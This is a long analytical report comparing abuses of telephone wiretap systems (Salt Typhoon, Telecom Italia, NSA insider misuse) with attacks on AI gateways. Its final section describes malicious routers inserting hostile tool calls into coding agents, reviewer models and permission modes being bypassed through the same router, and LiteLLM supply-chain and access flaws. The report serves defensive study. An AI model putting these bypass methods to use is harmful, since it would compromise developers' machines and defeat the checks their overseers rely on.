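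Google has not confirmed any of this. It declined to comment in 2013 and, according to Wired, also refused to answer the question in 2010. The government may not know how much the hackers saw. Fox Business' *China Hackers Targeted Spy Info in Google Attack* reports that Google told the FBI about the database soon after detecting the breach, but turned away an FBI agent who wanted to investigate at its headquarters. Google and the Justice Department then argued for months over access to the logs.

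A remark by David Aucsmith, a Microsoft executive, does not independently support the Post's sources. He said at a conference in 2013 that attackers had been looking for Microsoft accounts under lawful wiretap orders. But iTnews' *Google hackers wanted intel on Chinese spook monitoring* reports that he later told a trade magazine he had been relying on what he had read about the Google attack, not on any findings by Microsoft.

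If those sources are right, the hackers stole records about surveillance. No one has reported that they used Google's warrant system to retrieve the contents of a mailbox, so the case does not meet the definition of a hijack.

### Salt Typhoon: way in, target or tool

Salt Typhoon is the most important of the four cases for US policy, but the role of the wiretap systems is also hardest to determine in this case. The first reports, in October 2024, named AT&T, Verizon and Lumen as victims. The known total later rose to at least nine telephone and broadband companies.

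The FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, listed three kinds of harm in a joint statement. The hackers stole customers' call records. They compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied some of the information that US law enforcement had requested under court orders. Call records are ordinary business data that carriers would hold even without a wiretap law. The court-order information is what connects the campaign with lawful interception.

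*Chinese telecom espionage began with 'much broader' aims, officials say* (Nextgov/FCW, 2024) reports that a senior FBI official confirmed the hackers had accessed the systems carriers maintain under CALEA, but said these were not necessarily the first point of entry in every case. Forensic analysis at two of the victims had placed the hackers in other parts of the network. Some early commentators had assumed that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems. Two months before the FBI's statement, Schneier (2024), in *China Possibly Hacking US "Lawful Access" Backdoor*, inferred from the wording of a newspaper report that they had attacked an intermediary between the government and the carriers.

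The wiretap systems were probably not the main target either. The court-order material had first suggested that the hackers were after US foreign-intelligence surveillance. Fortune (2024) reported that by December 2024 officials thought the hackers wanted to get deep into the carriers' systems and gain broad access to Americans' information.

The hackers may also have used the wiretap systems to intercept communications themselves. Officials said that the hackers had intercepted audio and text in some cases and had targeted both presidential campaigns, including Donald Trump and JD Vance, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers* states that access to the carriers' lawful-intercept systems let the hackers directly target the calls of major political figures. If so, Salt Typhoon was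 a hijack on a larger scale than Athens.

But the joint statement does not make that connection. It lists the compromised communications and the copied court-order information as separate findings and does not explain how the hackers obtained either. Intruders who control enough of a carrier's other equipment may be able to read unencrypted messages without using its wiretap system. On the public evidence, Salt Typhoon was certainly a breach of wiretap systems and quite possibly a hijack.

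The full extent of the campaign may never become public. In December 2024 a senior official told reporters that the government could not say with certainty that the hackers were out of the networks. The FBI, unusually, recommended that Americans use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which prevents the carrier, and therefore anyone who has taken over its equipment, from reading messages. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, cites evidence that the campaign was still going on in February 2025.

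### The regulator's response and the 2022 warning

The FCC's short-lived ruling of January 2025, which read CALEA as a duty to secure whole networks, was an explicit response to Salt Typhoon, according to EPIC's *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025). The FCC proposed further rules at the same time. The whole-network approach fitted the facts of the campaign fairly well, because securing the wiretap system alone is not enough if hackers can enter through another part of the network and then move to it.

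The FCC's reversal ten months later left in place CALEA's older requirement that an employee take part in starting each tap. That requirement helps guard against an official or employee who tries to skip the procedure, but it does much less against an intruder who has taken over the employee's machines.

Congress has so far considered a softer approach, a bill that would set up a group of government and industry representatives to write voluntary best practices. Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced it in September 2026, nearly two years after the hack became public (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*).

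The public learned in November 2026 that the government had been warned before the campaign became known. A 111-page report on telephone network security, commissioned by CISA and completed in June 2022, found "major structural vulnerabilities" and warned that attackers could easily compromise US networks from anywhere in the world. CISA shared the report with other agencies and members of Congress but did not publish it. EPIC sued under the Freedom of Information Act in 2025 and later obtained a redacted copy.

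Claims Journal's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026), an investigation by Bloomberg News, gives competing explanations for why the report was kept secret. Kevin Briggs, a former CISA official who helped commission the report, says his superiors feared that publishing it would damage the agency's relations with the phone industry. CISA told the court that the report was privileged, and that it had not acted on the recommendations because the report lacked the information needed to verify its technical claims. Senator Ron Wyden believes that if the report had been published in 2022, Congress could have imposed security standards in time to prevent the hacks.

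Wyden's claim is hard to support in full, because the report is mostly about a different weakness, in Signaling System 7 (SS7), an old protocol that phone networks use to exchange instructions about calls and messages. Two former officials told Bloomberg that Salt Typhoon did not use SS7 to get into US networks, though one of them said the hackers had used it for some early reconnaissance. The industry's trade group, CTIA, says 4G and 5G networks do not use SS7, but EPIC points out that the report also covers Diameter, another signalling protocol. Mandatory standards might still have helped if Congress had made them broad enough to cover the weaknesses Salt Typhoon exploited, but the report did not predict an attack on wiretap systems.

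The warning does show how many ways there are to spy on a phone network without touching its lawful-intercept equipment. In August 2026, a House investigation found another possible weakness: three Chinese state-owned telecoms firms still had equipment, data-centre space or network ties in the United States. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, though traffic can cross a network without its owner's involvement. These other weaknesses limit what can be concluded about CALEA from Salt Typhoon, because phone networks would still be vulnerable if a country repealed its wiretap law.

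### The FBI's surveillance data, 2026

Wiretap data can also leak from the agency that receives it. On 17 February 2026, the FBI began investigating abnormal activity on one of its own systems. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026) describes the affected networks as the ones the bureau uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. They contained electronic surveillance data and personal information about people under investigation. The FBI said the intruders got in through a third party it did not name, and classed the breach as a "major incident" under federal information-security law.

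The system stored data from pen registers, which record the numbers a phone calls, and trap-and-trace devices, which record the numbers that call it. Neither records what people say. The breach exposed the phone numbers of surveillance targets, according to people familiar with a Justice Department notice to Congress.

A phone number doesn't always identify its owner, but the numbers can help an intruder map a target's network of associates. A foreign intelligence service can also simply look for its own agents' numbers. If it finds one, it knows that the FBI is on to that person. John Fokker, a former Dutch police official who now works for the security company Trellix, told Nextgov/FCW that a foreign service could use such data to decide whom to cut ties with and whom to bring home, and to learn whether an asset was compromised. An agent's absence from the list would also be useful to know,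 although the FBI may watch people by other means.

The Wall Street Journal reported that investigators suspected hackers linked to China. Nextgov/FCW could not confirm a definite link.

No published account describes the intruders starting a tap or listening to a call, so this was a theft of surveillance data, not a takeover of the wiretaps. The location of the breach matters because a lawful tap sends its results to a computer that the carrier does not control. Even a carrier that guarded its own wiretap system perfectly could have had its customers' names and numbers exposed. In this case, a supplier or other third party added another way in.

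### Features the cases share

People who warn about wiretap systems usually point to four weaknesses: an unused tapping function, a design that hides taps, poor records, and a target list worth stealing. None of the four cases clearly shows all of these weaknesses.

| Case | Idle function | Hidden by design | Poor records | List worth stealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | Yes | Yes, and the rootkit hid more | Yes | No, the intruders brought their own |
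| Google | No sign of one | Not known | Logs existed, but Google and the government fought over them | Yes, according to unnamed officials |
| Salt Typhoon | No, the systems were in use | Yes, though its role is unknown | Possibly, since officials could not establish the full extent | Yes, officials confirmed the copying of court-order information |
| FBI | No, the system was in use | Not known | The FBI noticed the intrusion itself | Yes, according to people familiar with the notice to Congress |

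An unused function is dangerous because its owner has no reason to watch it. Vodafone had no wiretapping staff who might have noticed a strange entry, and no budget for auditing a product it had not bought. This weakness appears in only one case, but it is the easiest to fix, since an operator can ask the manufacturer to leave out functions it does not need.

Concealment is harder to remove, because a wiretap that the target can detect is useless. The law and the technical standards therefore require taps to be silent, which also hides illegal taps. Warrant checks and employee approval are meant to separate legitimate users from illegitimate ones, so Schneier's argument that the technology cannot distinguish good users from bad ones is a little too strong. But those checks apply only where staff enter a tap. The Athens intruders bypassed them by working in the exchange's own software, where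 the RES carried out any instruction it received.

Fixing one of the last two weaknesses can worsen the other. Vodafone's short-lived logs and missing approval list made the Athens taps hard to detect and the culprits almost impossible to find. A better system would have recorded every tap, who ordered it and under which warrant, and kept the records for years. Google's database reportedly held years of such information, which made it attractive to a foreign intelligence service. An operator that improves its records for its auditors also has to store them where an intruder in the main network cannot read them.

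## Wiretap systems abused by the people who ran them

The intruders in Athens needed rare programming skills to turn on the tapping function. People who work with a wiretap system already have access to it, and may only need to type in a number to use it for a forbidden purpose, which is called insider abuse.

Insider abuse takes three main forms. In private misuse, an employee spies for personal reasons and hides it from the employer. In an organisation's illegal programme, managers direct the spying, so reporting it to a manager may achieve nothing. In abuse of direct access, a state agency misuses its own connection to the phone network. The agency can start a tap without asking the phone company, so nobody outside the agency has to know. Direct access can be legal, but it makes illegal taps much easier.

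### NSA staff who spied on their partners

In August 2013, Senator Charles Grassley asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign communications for the US government, about deliberate misuse of its surveillance powers. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) replied with a list of 12 confirmed cases since January 2003. In at least eight of them, an employee or service member spied on a spouse, lover or former partner.

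One NSA employee posted abroad suspected her husband of being unfaithful. She found a foreign number in his phone and set the agency's system to collect its calls, which captured her husband's voice. Another employee entered the numbers of nine foreign women between about 1998 and 2003 and listened to their conversations. A serviceman searched for six of his ex-girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access, and later said he had wanted to practise. A few cases were unrelated to romance, including that of a service member who looked up a foreign country's phone numbers to help him learn the language.

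The NSA staff used the agency's own collection systems, not a US carrier's lawful-intercept equipment, and most of their targets were foreigners. The cases are still useful because the inspector general usually explained how each one was discovered.

| How the misuse came to light | Cases | Time until discovery | What happened to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie-detector test or the person's own admission | 5 | From under a year to seven years, where known | Four left before any discipline; one received a reprimand and a suspension |
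| Audit of system logs | 4 | Four days in one case, within the same year in the others | All four received a penalty or lost access |
| NSA compliance office | 1 | Less than two years | Resigned before dismissal |
| A woman's suspicion that the man was listening to her calls | 1 | About five years | Suspended without pay, then resigned |
| Not stated | 1 | Not stated, but the misuse lasted from 2001 to 2003 | Resigned before any discipline |

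Of the twelve workers in the NSA's surveillance misuse cases, two retired, five resigned and the other five faced some consequence. Associated Press' *NSA watchdog details surveillance misuse* (2013) overstates the leniency when it reports that in nearly every case the workers could retire before anyone punished them. Six of the cases went to the Justice Department, and the only outcome given in the inspector general's letter is a decision not to prosecute. In two more cases, the NSA could not tell from its records whether it had made a referral.

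### The Telecom Italia affair

In 2002 Telecom Italia, the country's former telephone monopoly, moved its fixed-line work for the courts into a single unit inside its security department. Until then, 37 local offices had each dealt with the prosecutors in their area. One of the company's directors told a Senate inquiry into wiretapping that it wanted better security and coordination (Senato della Repubblica, *Indagine conoscitiva sul fenomeno delle intercettazioni telefoniche*, 2006). Giuliano Tavaroli joined as head of security in March 2003, so court orders to tap fixed lines passed through his department. The mobile arm, TIM, had its own unit for court requests, which handled most of the taps. In 2005 the group connected taps on 40,082 mobile lines and 13,582 fixed ones.

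Tavaroli led a team that compiled illegal files on politicians, bankers, business rivals, journalists and footballers, according to the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano. The official record points mainly to call records, which list who called whom and when, and much less to recorded conversations. People still usually call the affair a wiretapping scandal, and some accounts put the number of people tapped above 5,000. Telecom's staff connected a tapped line to a listening room at the prosecutor's office and could not hear the calls. Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, confirmed this after a 2005 investigation, described in its *Interception of Communications*.

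Telecom's new chairman, Guido Rossi, told the Italian Senate in October 2006 that a Milan judge's 344-page order in the case did not accuse Tavaroli or any other employee of intercepting calls. Rossi had an interest in defending the company, but the order was online, so senators could check his claim. The abuse would still count as wiretapping under the IETF's broad definition.

A 2012 civil judgment of the Tribunale di Milano shows how simple the method could be. A TIM employee testified that Adamo Bove, a security manager, had asked her to investigate the footballer Christian Vieri. She used the computer in Bove's office and wrote down by hand the numbers that appeared most often in Vieri's incoming and outgoing calls. Tavaroli testified that the request came from Telecom's chief executive, also vice-president of Vieri's club, Inter Milan, and was meant to help the tyre maker Pirelli decide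 whether to use Vieri in an advertising campaign.

The court held Telecom liable for its staff even if they had acted for private ends, because their jobs had made the spying possible. An appeals court later agreed that both Telecom and Inter were liable, but cut the damages from about €1 million to €80,000, as Blitz Quotidiano reported.

The criminal cases ended unevenly:

- Tavaroli accepted a plea bargain of four years and two months.
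- In 2013 a Milan court convicted seven other people at first instance, shortly before the time limit for prosecution ran out. The longest sentence was seven and a half years, and the court awarded the victims €12 million.
- A judge had cleared a military intelligence official in 2010, partly on the merits and partly because of state secrecy and time limits, according to Blitz Quotidiano.
- Marco Tronchetti Provera, who had headed Telecom at the time, won an acquittal in 2018 on a charge of receiving data that Tavaroli's team had hacked from the investigation firm Kroll. He had refused to let the case lapse because he wanted to clear his name, according to the Italian news agency ANSA's *Kroll case* (2018).

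The courts did not settle whether the spying was a company programme. The judge in the 2010 proceedings wrote that Telecom and Pirelli had known about the spying and, as quoted by Blitz Quotidiano, that it tended to benefit "not the company as such but the controlling ownership". The 2013 court, however, treated Telecom as a victim and ordered the defendants to pay it a provisional €10 million. It is safest to call the affair a programme of the security department and to treat senior management's knowledge of it as disputed. An employee whose security manager asked for call records had little reason to expect that reporting the request to the security department would help.

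### Direct access in North Macedonia and Russia

In February 2015 the opposition party SDSM in North Macedonia began publishing recordings of phone calls involving the prime minister, other ministers, judges, mayors, opposition leaders and journalists. SDSM claimed to have more than 20,000 conversations. Privacy International's *The Right to Privacy in the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia* (2015) cites reports that about 20,000 people were tapped, which would be a much larger operation, since one person can easily account for hundreds of conversations.

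The European Commission recruited independent experts, the Senior Experts' Group, to investigate the scandal. Their report, *The former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia* (2015), traces it partly to the powers of the UBK, the national security service. Each of the country's three phone companies had to give the UBK equipment that mirrored the company's entire operational centre. The UBK could therefore tap calls "directly, autonomously and unimpeded", with or without a court order. It also carried out taps for the police, the customs service and the financial police, so it could interfere in their investigations.

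A former head of the UBK acknowledged to the experts that the recordings had been made inside the service's facilities. The experts thought the UBK appeared to have been working for the government, outside its legal mandate, to control officials, prosecutors, judges and political opponents.

Two parliamentary committees could have noticed the abuse, but one had never met. The other had met eight times since 2006 but had never inspected the UBK. At any given time, some of its members lacked the security clearance needed to see interception logs, and the UBK itself issued those clearances. Opposition members had also stayed away for more than a year because their party was boycotting parliament.

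The experts' main recommendation was to move the switching equipment from the UBK to the phone companies' premises. A company would turn on a tap only after receiving a court order, and would send the calls straight to the agency named in it. The UBK would no longer have the practical ability to capture calls by itself, and would stop acting as a go-between for the police. They also wanted separate rules for criminal and security taps, and a technical staff for the parliamentary committee. For the investigation already under way, they suggested seizing whatever logs existed and comparing them with the court orders.

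North Macedonia later created an agency called OTA to stand between the phone companies and the agencies that want taps. DCAF, a Geneva centre that studies the oversight of security services, notes that some provisions still allow interception that bypasses OTA.

The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar arrangement in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015). A Russian ministry had ordered mobile operators to install equipment that gave the security services and police direct access to all users' calls. Officials did not have to show a warrant to the operator or anyone else. The order also required that the equipment not log interceptions.

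The court accepted that no system can rule out a dishonest official, but found this one "particularly prone to abuse". It considered it an important safeguard for officials to show the phone company their authorisation, because the company can then check that one exists. The ban on logs also left supervisors with no way to discover a tap that lacked a warrant. The court based these conclusions on the design of the system, so the judgment is good evidence that officials could tap people illegally without detection, but it does not establish how often they did.

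### What the safeguards caught and missed

A warrant requirement did not expose the abuse in any of these cases. The UBK did not technically need a warrant, and US law does not require one for most NSA collection on foreigners abroad. Telecom Italia's staff already had call records for billing, customer service and fraud detection, so they could look people up without a court order. In Russia, judges often approved taps without asking for supporting material, and some of their orders covered every phone call in the area of a crime. In urgent cases, officials could tap for 48 hours before they needed a judge's approval.

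Warrants may still prevent a good deal of abuse without anyone hearing about it, because an official who expects a judge to refuse a wiretap may never request one.

Approval by a second person or organisation helps when the abuser cannot act without it. In North Macedonia, the security service could record conversations alone but had to bring a court order to a phone company to get call records, and the scandal was about recorded conversations. In Italy, the phone company's staff could get call records alone, while the conversations went to prosecutors, and the scandal was mostly about call records. This is only two countries, but in both the abuse happened where one organisation could act by itself.

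Requiring a phone company's approval offers little protection when the company's own managers abuse the system. Senator Felice Casson told the Italian Senate in November 2006 that there were illegal files on about 150 Telecom employees, 90% of whom dealt with the courts or worked on the network. Casson had asked the company why and received no answer. If the files were meant to pressure these employees, the pressure fell on the people best placed to object to an illegal search.

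A computer can also block improper searches, but only those its rules prohibit. An NSA employee searched for his home number and his foreign girlfriend's number. The system blocked the first search because the number belonged to an American, but returned data on his girlfriend's calls.

Logs have the best record of the three safeguards. They led to the NSA's quickest discoveries, including a search for an ex-girlfriend's emails that was found after four days. But all four cases that log audits caught were database searches. In the four cases where staff set the system to collect someone's calls over time, the abuse came out through a confession or, in one case, the target's own suspicions. This difference may only mean that the NSA's audits have improved, since three of the four collection cases date from 2004 or earlier.

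Rossi said that logs had identified the culprits in all but one of the dozen or so known leaks of call records at Telecom Italia over four years. The exception was apparently a case that the privacy regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, decided in June 2006. Someone had anonymously sent a man's spouse a 24-page list of his mobile calls, including some of his locations. The Garante's *Need for Enhanced Security Measures in Processing Telephone Traffic Data* (2006) explains that Telecom could not find out who had made the list because its systems recorded everything that ordinary users did, but only the logins of the technicians who ran the databases.

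The regulator gave Telecom 120 days to set up tamper-proof logs of every operation by every employee, including viewing a record. It also told the company to separate the job of granting access from the job of running the databases, so that technicians could not give themselves new access rights.

Telecom's anti-fraud program RADAR, which TIM had used since 1999, had an even larger gap. TIM had given up proper tracking of the program's users for speed and flexibility. Bove, the manager whose office computer was used for the search on Vieri, had found a flaw that let people enter the system without leaving a trace, and he reported it to Milan magistrates, according to EDRi's *Telecom Italia wiretapping scandal*. The company suspended RADAR and told senators that it had no evidence of misuse, but a program that did not properly track its users would have produced little evidence.

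Logs do not stop someone willing to risk being caught. Police in Naples later arrested two employees on suspicion of illegally extracting call records. According to Blitz Quotidiano, the two worked in the Telecom unit that served the courts, and the company's security department helped with the investigation.

### Known cases and undetected ones

Defenders of wiretap systems can reply that known cases of abuse are rare compared with lawful taps, and the figures seem to support them. The NSA confirmed 12 deliberate cases in more than ten years. Rossi knew of only two leaks from the Telecom unit that served the courts, and in 2005 alone the company gave the courts 158,210 lists of calls. Most people who run these systems probably follow the rules.

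But the number of known cases depends on how hard someone has looked, so a low count can mean that a system is well run or that nobody is checking it. Five of the NSA's 12 cases came to light through lie-detector tests or admissions, so an agency that relied only on the other methods would have reported seven and looked more honest. Russia could have reported none, because its system kept no logs for a supervisor to examine. In North Macedonia, the illegal recording went on for years before the leaks exposed it.

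For the same reason, the known cases do not show that a much larger number remain hidden. Journalists, courts and parliaments examine systems where something has already gone wrong, and a tap that ran properly and ended on time attracts no attention. North Macedonia's parliament had almost stopped checking the UBK, so the country's experience cannot simply be applied to countries with working oversight. No one knows what share of its abuse cases the NSA caught, so the total cannot be estimated from the 12 it found. To estimate how common abuse is, an auditor would have to take a random sample of all uses of a system and compare each with its authorisation.

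Counting cases also hides how much they differ in size. The worst offender on the NSA's list entered nine women's numbers and then some of their contacts' numbers. The tapping in North Macedonia would also count as one case, though it reached the prime minister, judges, the state prosecutor, opposition leaders and foreign diplomats. Even if abuse is rare per tap, one case in which a government's security service controls the system can do more damage than all 12 NSA cases.

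## How AI gateways have been attacked and misused

Most of the known wiretap abuses came to light because a system malfunctioned or someone disclosed them. AI gateways are easier to investigate because anyone can buy access to one, send test traffic and examine what comes back. Researchers have also put decoy gateways on the internet and recorded who attacked them. Nearly all of the evidence on gateways dates from 2026.

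This section covers three kinds of harm: stealing credentials, reading traffic and altering agent actions. The stolen credentials can be provider keys stored in the gateway, or passwords and keys in the messages that pass through it.

### Testing 428 routers

For *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026), Liu, Shou and colleagues tested 428 routers, their term for gateways to model providers. They bought access to 28 from the Chinese online marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

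A blog account of the study, *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), describes the procedure. For each router, the researchers opened an account and connected a coding agent running in a sandbox. They gave the agent randomly selected tasks that would normally lead it to run commands, install packages and edit files. The sandbox executed every tool call the router returned, while monitoring software checked for unexpected network connections, changed files and unusual processes. A second AI agent then reviewed the suspicious runs and classified each as benign, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

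The researchers also baited the traffic with credentials for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform, and the private key to a wallet holding a little of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. A router has no legitimate use for either.

| What happened | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| The router returned a tool call with malicious code in it | 1 | 8 |
| Someone used a planted AWS credential after it passed through | 0 | 17 |
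| Someone emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

A router counted as malicious only if it changed a tool call into a command or package that an attacker controlled, so harmless reformatting did not qualify. Two of the nine malicious routers behaved normally until certain conditions were met, so a short test would have missed them. Others in the sample may have had triggers that the researchers never set off, so nine is a minimum.

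The 17 cases of used credentials are harder to interpret because they show that someone used a credential after it passed through a particular router, but not who. A request may pass through several resellers. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), another commentary on the study, points out that any of them could have leaked the credential, or that an automated scanner could have picked it up from a badly secured machine. The customer has lost the credential in any case, but these cases don't prove that the router operators stole it. The same doubt applies to some extent to the nine cases of changed tool calls, because a service further along the chain could have made the change.

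### What the sample says about company gateways

Nine out of 428 routers is 2.1%, but this is not the chance that an ordinary company's gateway is malicious, because the study sampled the part of the market where trouble is most likely. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, where people use resellers because direct access to American models is restricted or expensive. The sellers are often anonymous, and two open-source templates account for most of the free services. The study did not cover gateways that companies run for their own staff or invitation-only services.

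An employer also has different motives from an anonymous reseller, because it gains nothing from stealing its own passwords or sabotaging its own programmers. One of its employees might still gain from either.

The same mechanism applies to company gateways, because they handle the same readable traffic and none of the four agent programs that Liu and colleagues examined checked whether a reply had changed after leaving the provider. The study is therefore good evidence of what an attacker who controls a gateway can do, but it provides almost no evidence of how often attackers control company gateways.

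The figure for paid routers is weak evidence even about the grey market. If the 28 had been a random sample, finding one malicious router among them would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 18%. The study cannot show whether paying for a router makes it safer.

### A leaked key and 40 badly secured relays

Liu and colleagues also tested whether an honest router could expose its customers. They leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators use. Other people used the key to generate 100 million tokens, and the traffic exposed more than seven Codex sessions. The researchers could not always tell whether a router operator, an unrelated person or someone further down a chain had obtained the key.

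They then set up deliberately weak relay services on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, the decoys drew more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Much of that was probably automated scanning. But some people built the decoys into working routes, so real users' requests began to flow through them. The decoys handled about two billion tokens and roughly 13 gigabytes of readable prompts and replies. This traffic included 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines, and 99 credentials.

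The people in those sessions could not see that their source code was passing through a stranger's server. By luck, the strangers were researchers, who kept only aggregate data and hashes of what they saw. An operator who buys cheap capacity from someone else can unintentionally expose customers in this way.

In 401 of the 440 sessions, the agent ran its tool calls without asking for approval. Whoever controlled the relay could have inserted an undisguised malicious command, and no one would have seen it before it ran.

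### From an altered reply to an executed command

Liu and colleagues built a malicious router and found that its altered tool calls reached the four agent programs in a valid form at least 99.6% of the time. The result doesn't show whether the agents would carry out those calls, since a permission prompt or a sandbox might still stop a bad command.

Fu and colleagues tested the last step in July 2026. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 for each of four purposes: running hostile code, adding bugs, stealing private data and installing bad packages. They recorded coding agents working on three real bug-fixing tasks, then replayed the recordings with one malicious call inserted at a random point. Everything else in the run stayed the same, so they could attribute any new behaviour to the inserted call. Each setting of the experiment took 1,200 runs.

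None of the four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) blocked any inserted calls, whether the router replaced the provider's whole reply or blended the extra command into the model's wording. This was true under every built-in permission setting tested.

Some of those settings did not help even though they restrict or review the agent's actions. Claude Code's planning mode instructs the model only to read files, but a tool call that the router inserts never goes through the model. Other settings have a second model review risky actions, but the agents sent the review requests through the same router, which could tamper with them too.

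In one run, an agent was fixing a false alarm in a program that checks database code. On the fourth turn, it received an inserted call to download a script from the internet and run it. The agent did so without triggering any review, then continued fixing the bug.

A developer might not notice anything wrong after a router inserts a malicious call. With four different models behind Claude Code, the insertion reduced the share of tasks completed by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points.

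Two extra safeguards helped somewhat:

| Safeguard | Malicious calls blocked | Harmless calls as a share of everything blocked |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved web domains and packages | 31–44% | 30–44% |
| Review by a second model, contacted directly and not through the router | 39–64% | 9–53% |

The zero is more reliable than the percentages for the safeguards because it did not vary across agents, settings or models. The percentages depend heavily on which attacks the researchers chose to write, and the researchers used only three tasks and ran each combination once. The study also left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person repeatedly approves actions, so its results do not apply to a developer who reads every command. The decoy sessions suggest, however, that such developers are a minority of these routers' users.

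### The poisoned LiteLLM releases

A company can avoid anonymous resellers by running its own gateway, but it then depends on whoever supplies the software. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the open-source gateway LiteLLM on PyPI.

The attack seems to have begun with Trivy, a security tool that scans software for known weaknesses. LiteLLM's developers ran it in the automated system that tests and builds their releases. Such a system often holds the credentials for publishing new versions, and a scanner running inside it may be able to reach them. Attackers had already compromised Trivy. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the developers believe that credentials stolen in that compromise let the attackers into the publishing process. The attackers then bypassed LiteLLM's official release procedure and uploaded their versions directly to PyPI.

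The malicious code searched each computer for cloud credentials, database passwords, server login keys, and other secrets. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes. Some people at risk may never have chosen LiteLLM, because other AI software installs it automatically.

LiteLLM and Help Net Security give different causes for the attack. LiteLLM's account is probably right, because its developers had access to their own systems and had brought in Google's Mandiant security team to help investigate. Help Net Security attributes the attack to dependency confusion, in which a build system fetches an attacker's package instead of an internal one with the same name.

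*The Cost of Proxies* greatly overstates the attack's reach by claiming that it exposed every LiteLLM installation. The official Docker image was unaffected because it uses fixed versions of its components and did not draw on the poisoned packages. LiteLLM's own cloud service and anyone who did not install or upgrade during the attack were also safe. LiteLLM's statement gives no number of victims.

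One of the altered files handles requests and replies in LiteLLM. Code running there could in principle have read or changed an agent's traffic, but LiteLLM's maintainers describe only the theft of secrets.

### Unlocked gateways and custom safety checks

Some operators leave their gateways open by keeping the default master key or requiring no key. Researchers at the security company Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM installations that anyone could reach from the internet. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, reports that 9.6% of them, or about 295, were open in one of these ways. This figure excludes gateways behind company firewalls, whose operators have already taken more care than most of those in the scan.

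The usual worry about an unlocked gateway is that strangers will run up its owner's bill. Wiz found that they could also attack LiteLLM through its safety features. LiteLLM lets an administrator add a custom check, such as a filter for customer records, by writing a short program that the gateway runs on its own server. Anyone with administrator access could submit a malicious program instead and gain full control of the machine, and LiteLLM treated every visitor as an administrator if the installation had no key.

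This finding matters to the argument for central monitoring because a gateway that lets its owner customise how it inspects traffic needs a way to run the owner's code, and an intruder who gets that far can use it too. LiteLLM has fixed the flaw, but Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes an earlier one in the same feature. It was disclosed on 10 April 2026, and within days attackers were trying to exploit it on Zenity's decoys.

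Wiz found a separate flaw in how LiteLLM checked logins for its connections to tools. When a login failed, the gateway could still treat the visitor as logged in. Depending on the owner's setup, an intruder could then query a company's database or read its code without touching any agent's traffic. Wiz confirmed the flaw on hundreds of installations and later saw attackers using it against its decoys.

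CISA has added the login flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The listing does not cover the flaw in custom safety checks. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that CISA had listed another LiteLLM flaw in June 2026, in a function for testing new tool connections. Outside researchers have linked Qilin, a group that extorts companies by locking their files, to attacks that combine that flaw with a second one.

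A third problem undercut one of the main reasons for having a gateway, which is to keep the provider's key away from individual employees. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes a flaw, fixed in August 2026, that let any logged-in user make LiteLLM send its provider keys to an address the user chose. An employee with a small budget and a limited credential could have obtained the company's main key.

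LiteLLM is open source and widely used (in about a third of cloud environments, according to Wiz's data), so researchers and attackers both examine it closely. Less popular gateways may have similar flaws that nobody has looked for, so the flaws found in LiteLLM do not show that it is worse than its competitors.

### What attackers wanted from gateways

In the attacks recorded so far, most intruders apparently wanted computing power, keys and free use of AI models. Over 90 days, intruders on Wiz's decoys took LiteLLM's master key from memory and installed cryptocurrency miners. What they targeted in memory suggests that someone had studied how LiteLLM works.

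Decoys show what attackers attempt rather than the harm to real organisations, but there are also some real cases. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) describes how intruders used a LiteLLM gateway with access to Amazon's hosted models to mine cryptocurrency. Microsoft's analysis of attacks on exposed AI systems, *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), also found attackers exploiting LiteLLM gateways, collecting credentials and mining cryptocurrency.

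Attackers also sell stolen access to models. Techzine's *first large scale llmjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign in which one group scanned for exposed AI services and others checked the access and sold it. Decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026.

Large request counts can mislead because much of the activity is only reconnaissance. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports that 14 decoy servers received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. Only about 6% of the addresses sent a request for a model to generate anything. About three quarters of the requests were attempts to find out what was on the server, such as which models it offered.

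Moses (2026) reports on Amazon's security blog that MadPot, the company's network of decoys, received requests from criminals' AI agents between 3 October and 5 November. The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source security-testing framework, and their requests contained working memory from the attackers' campaigns. According to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*, the agents were looking for keys in LiteLLM and in Dify, a program for building AI applications.

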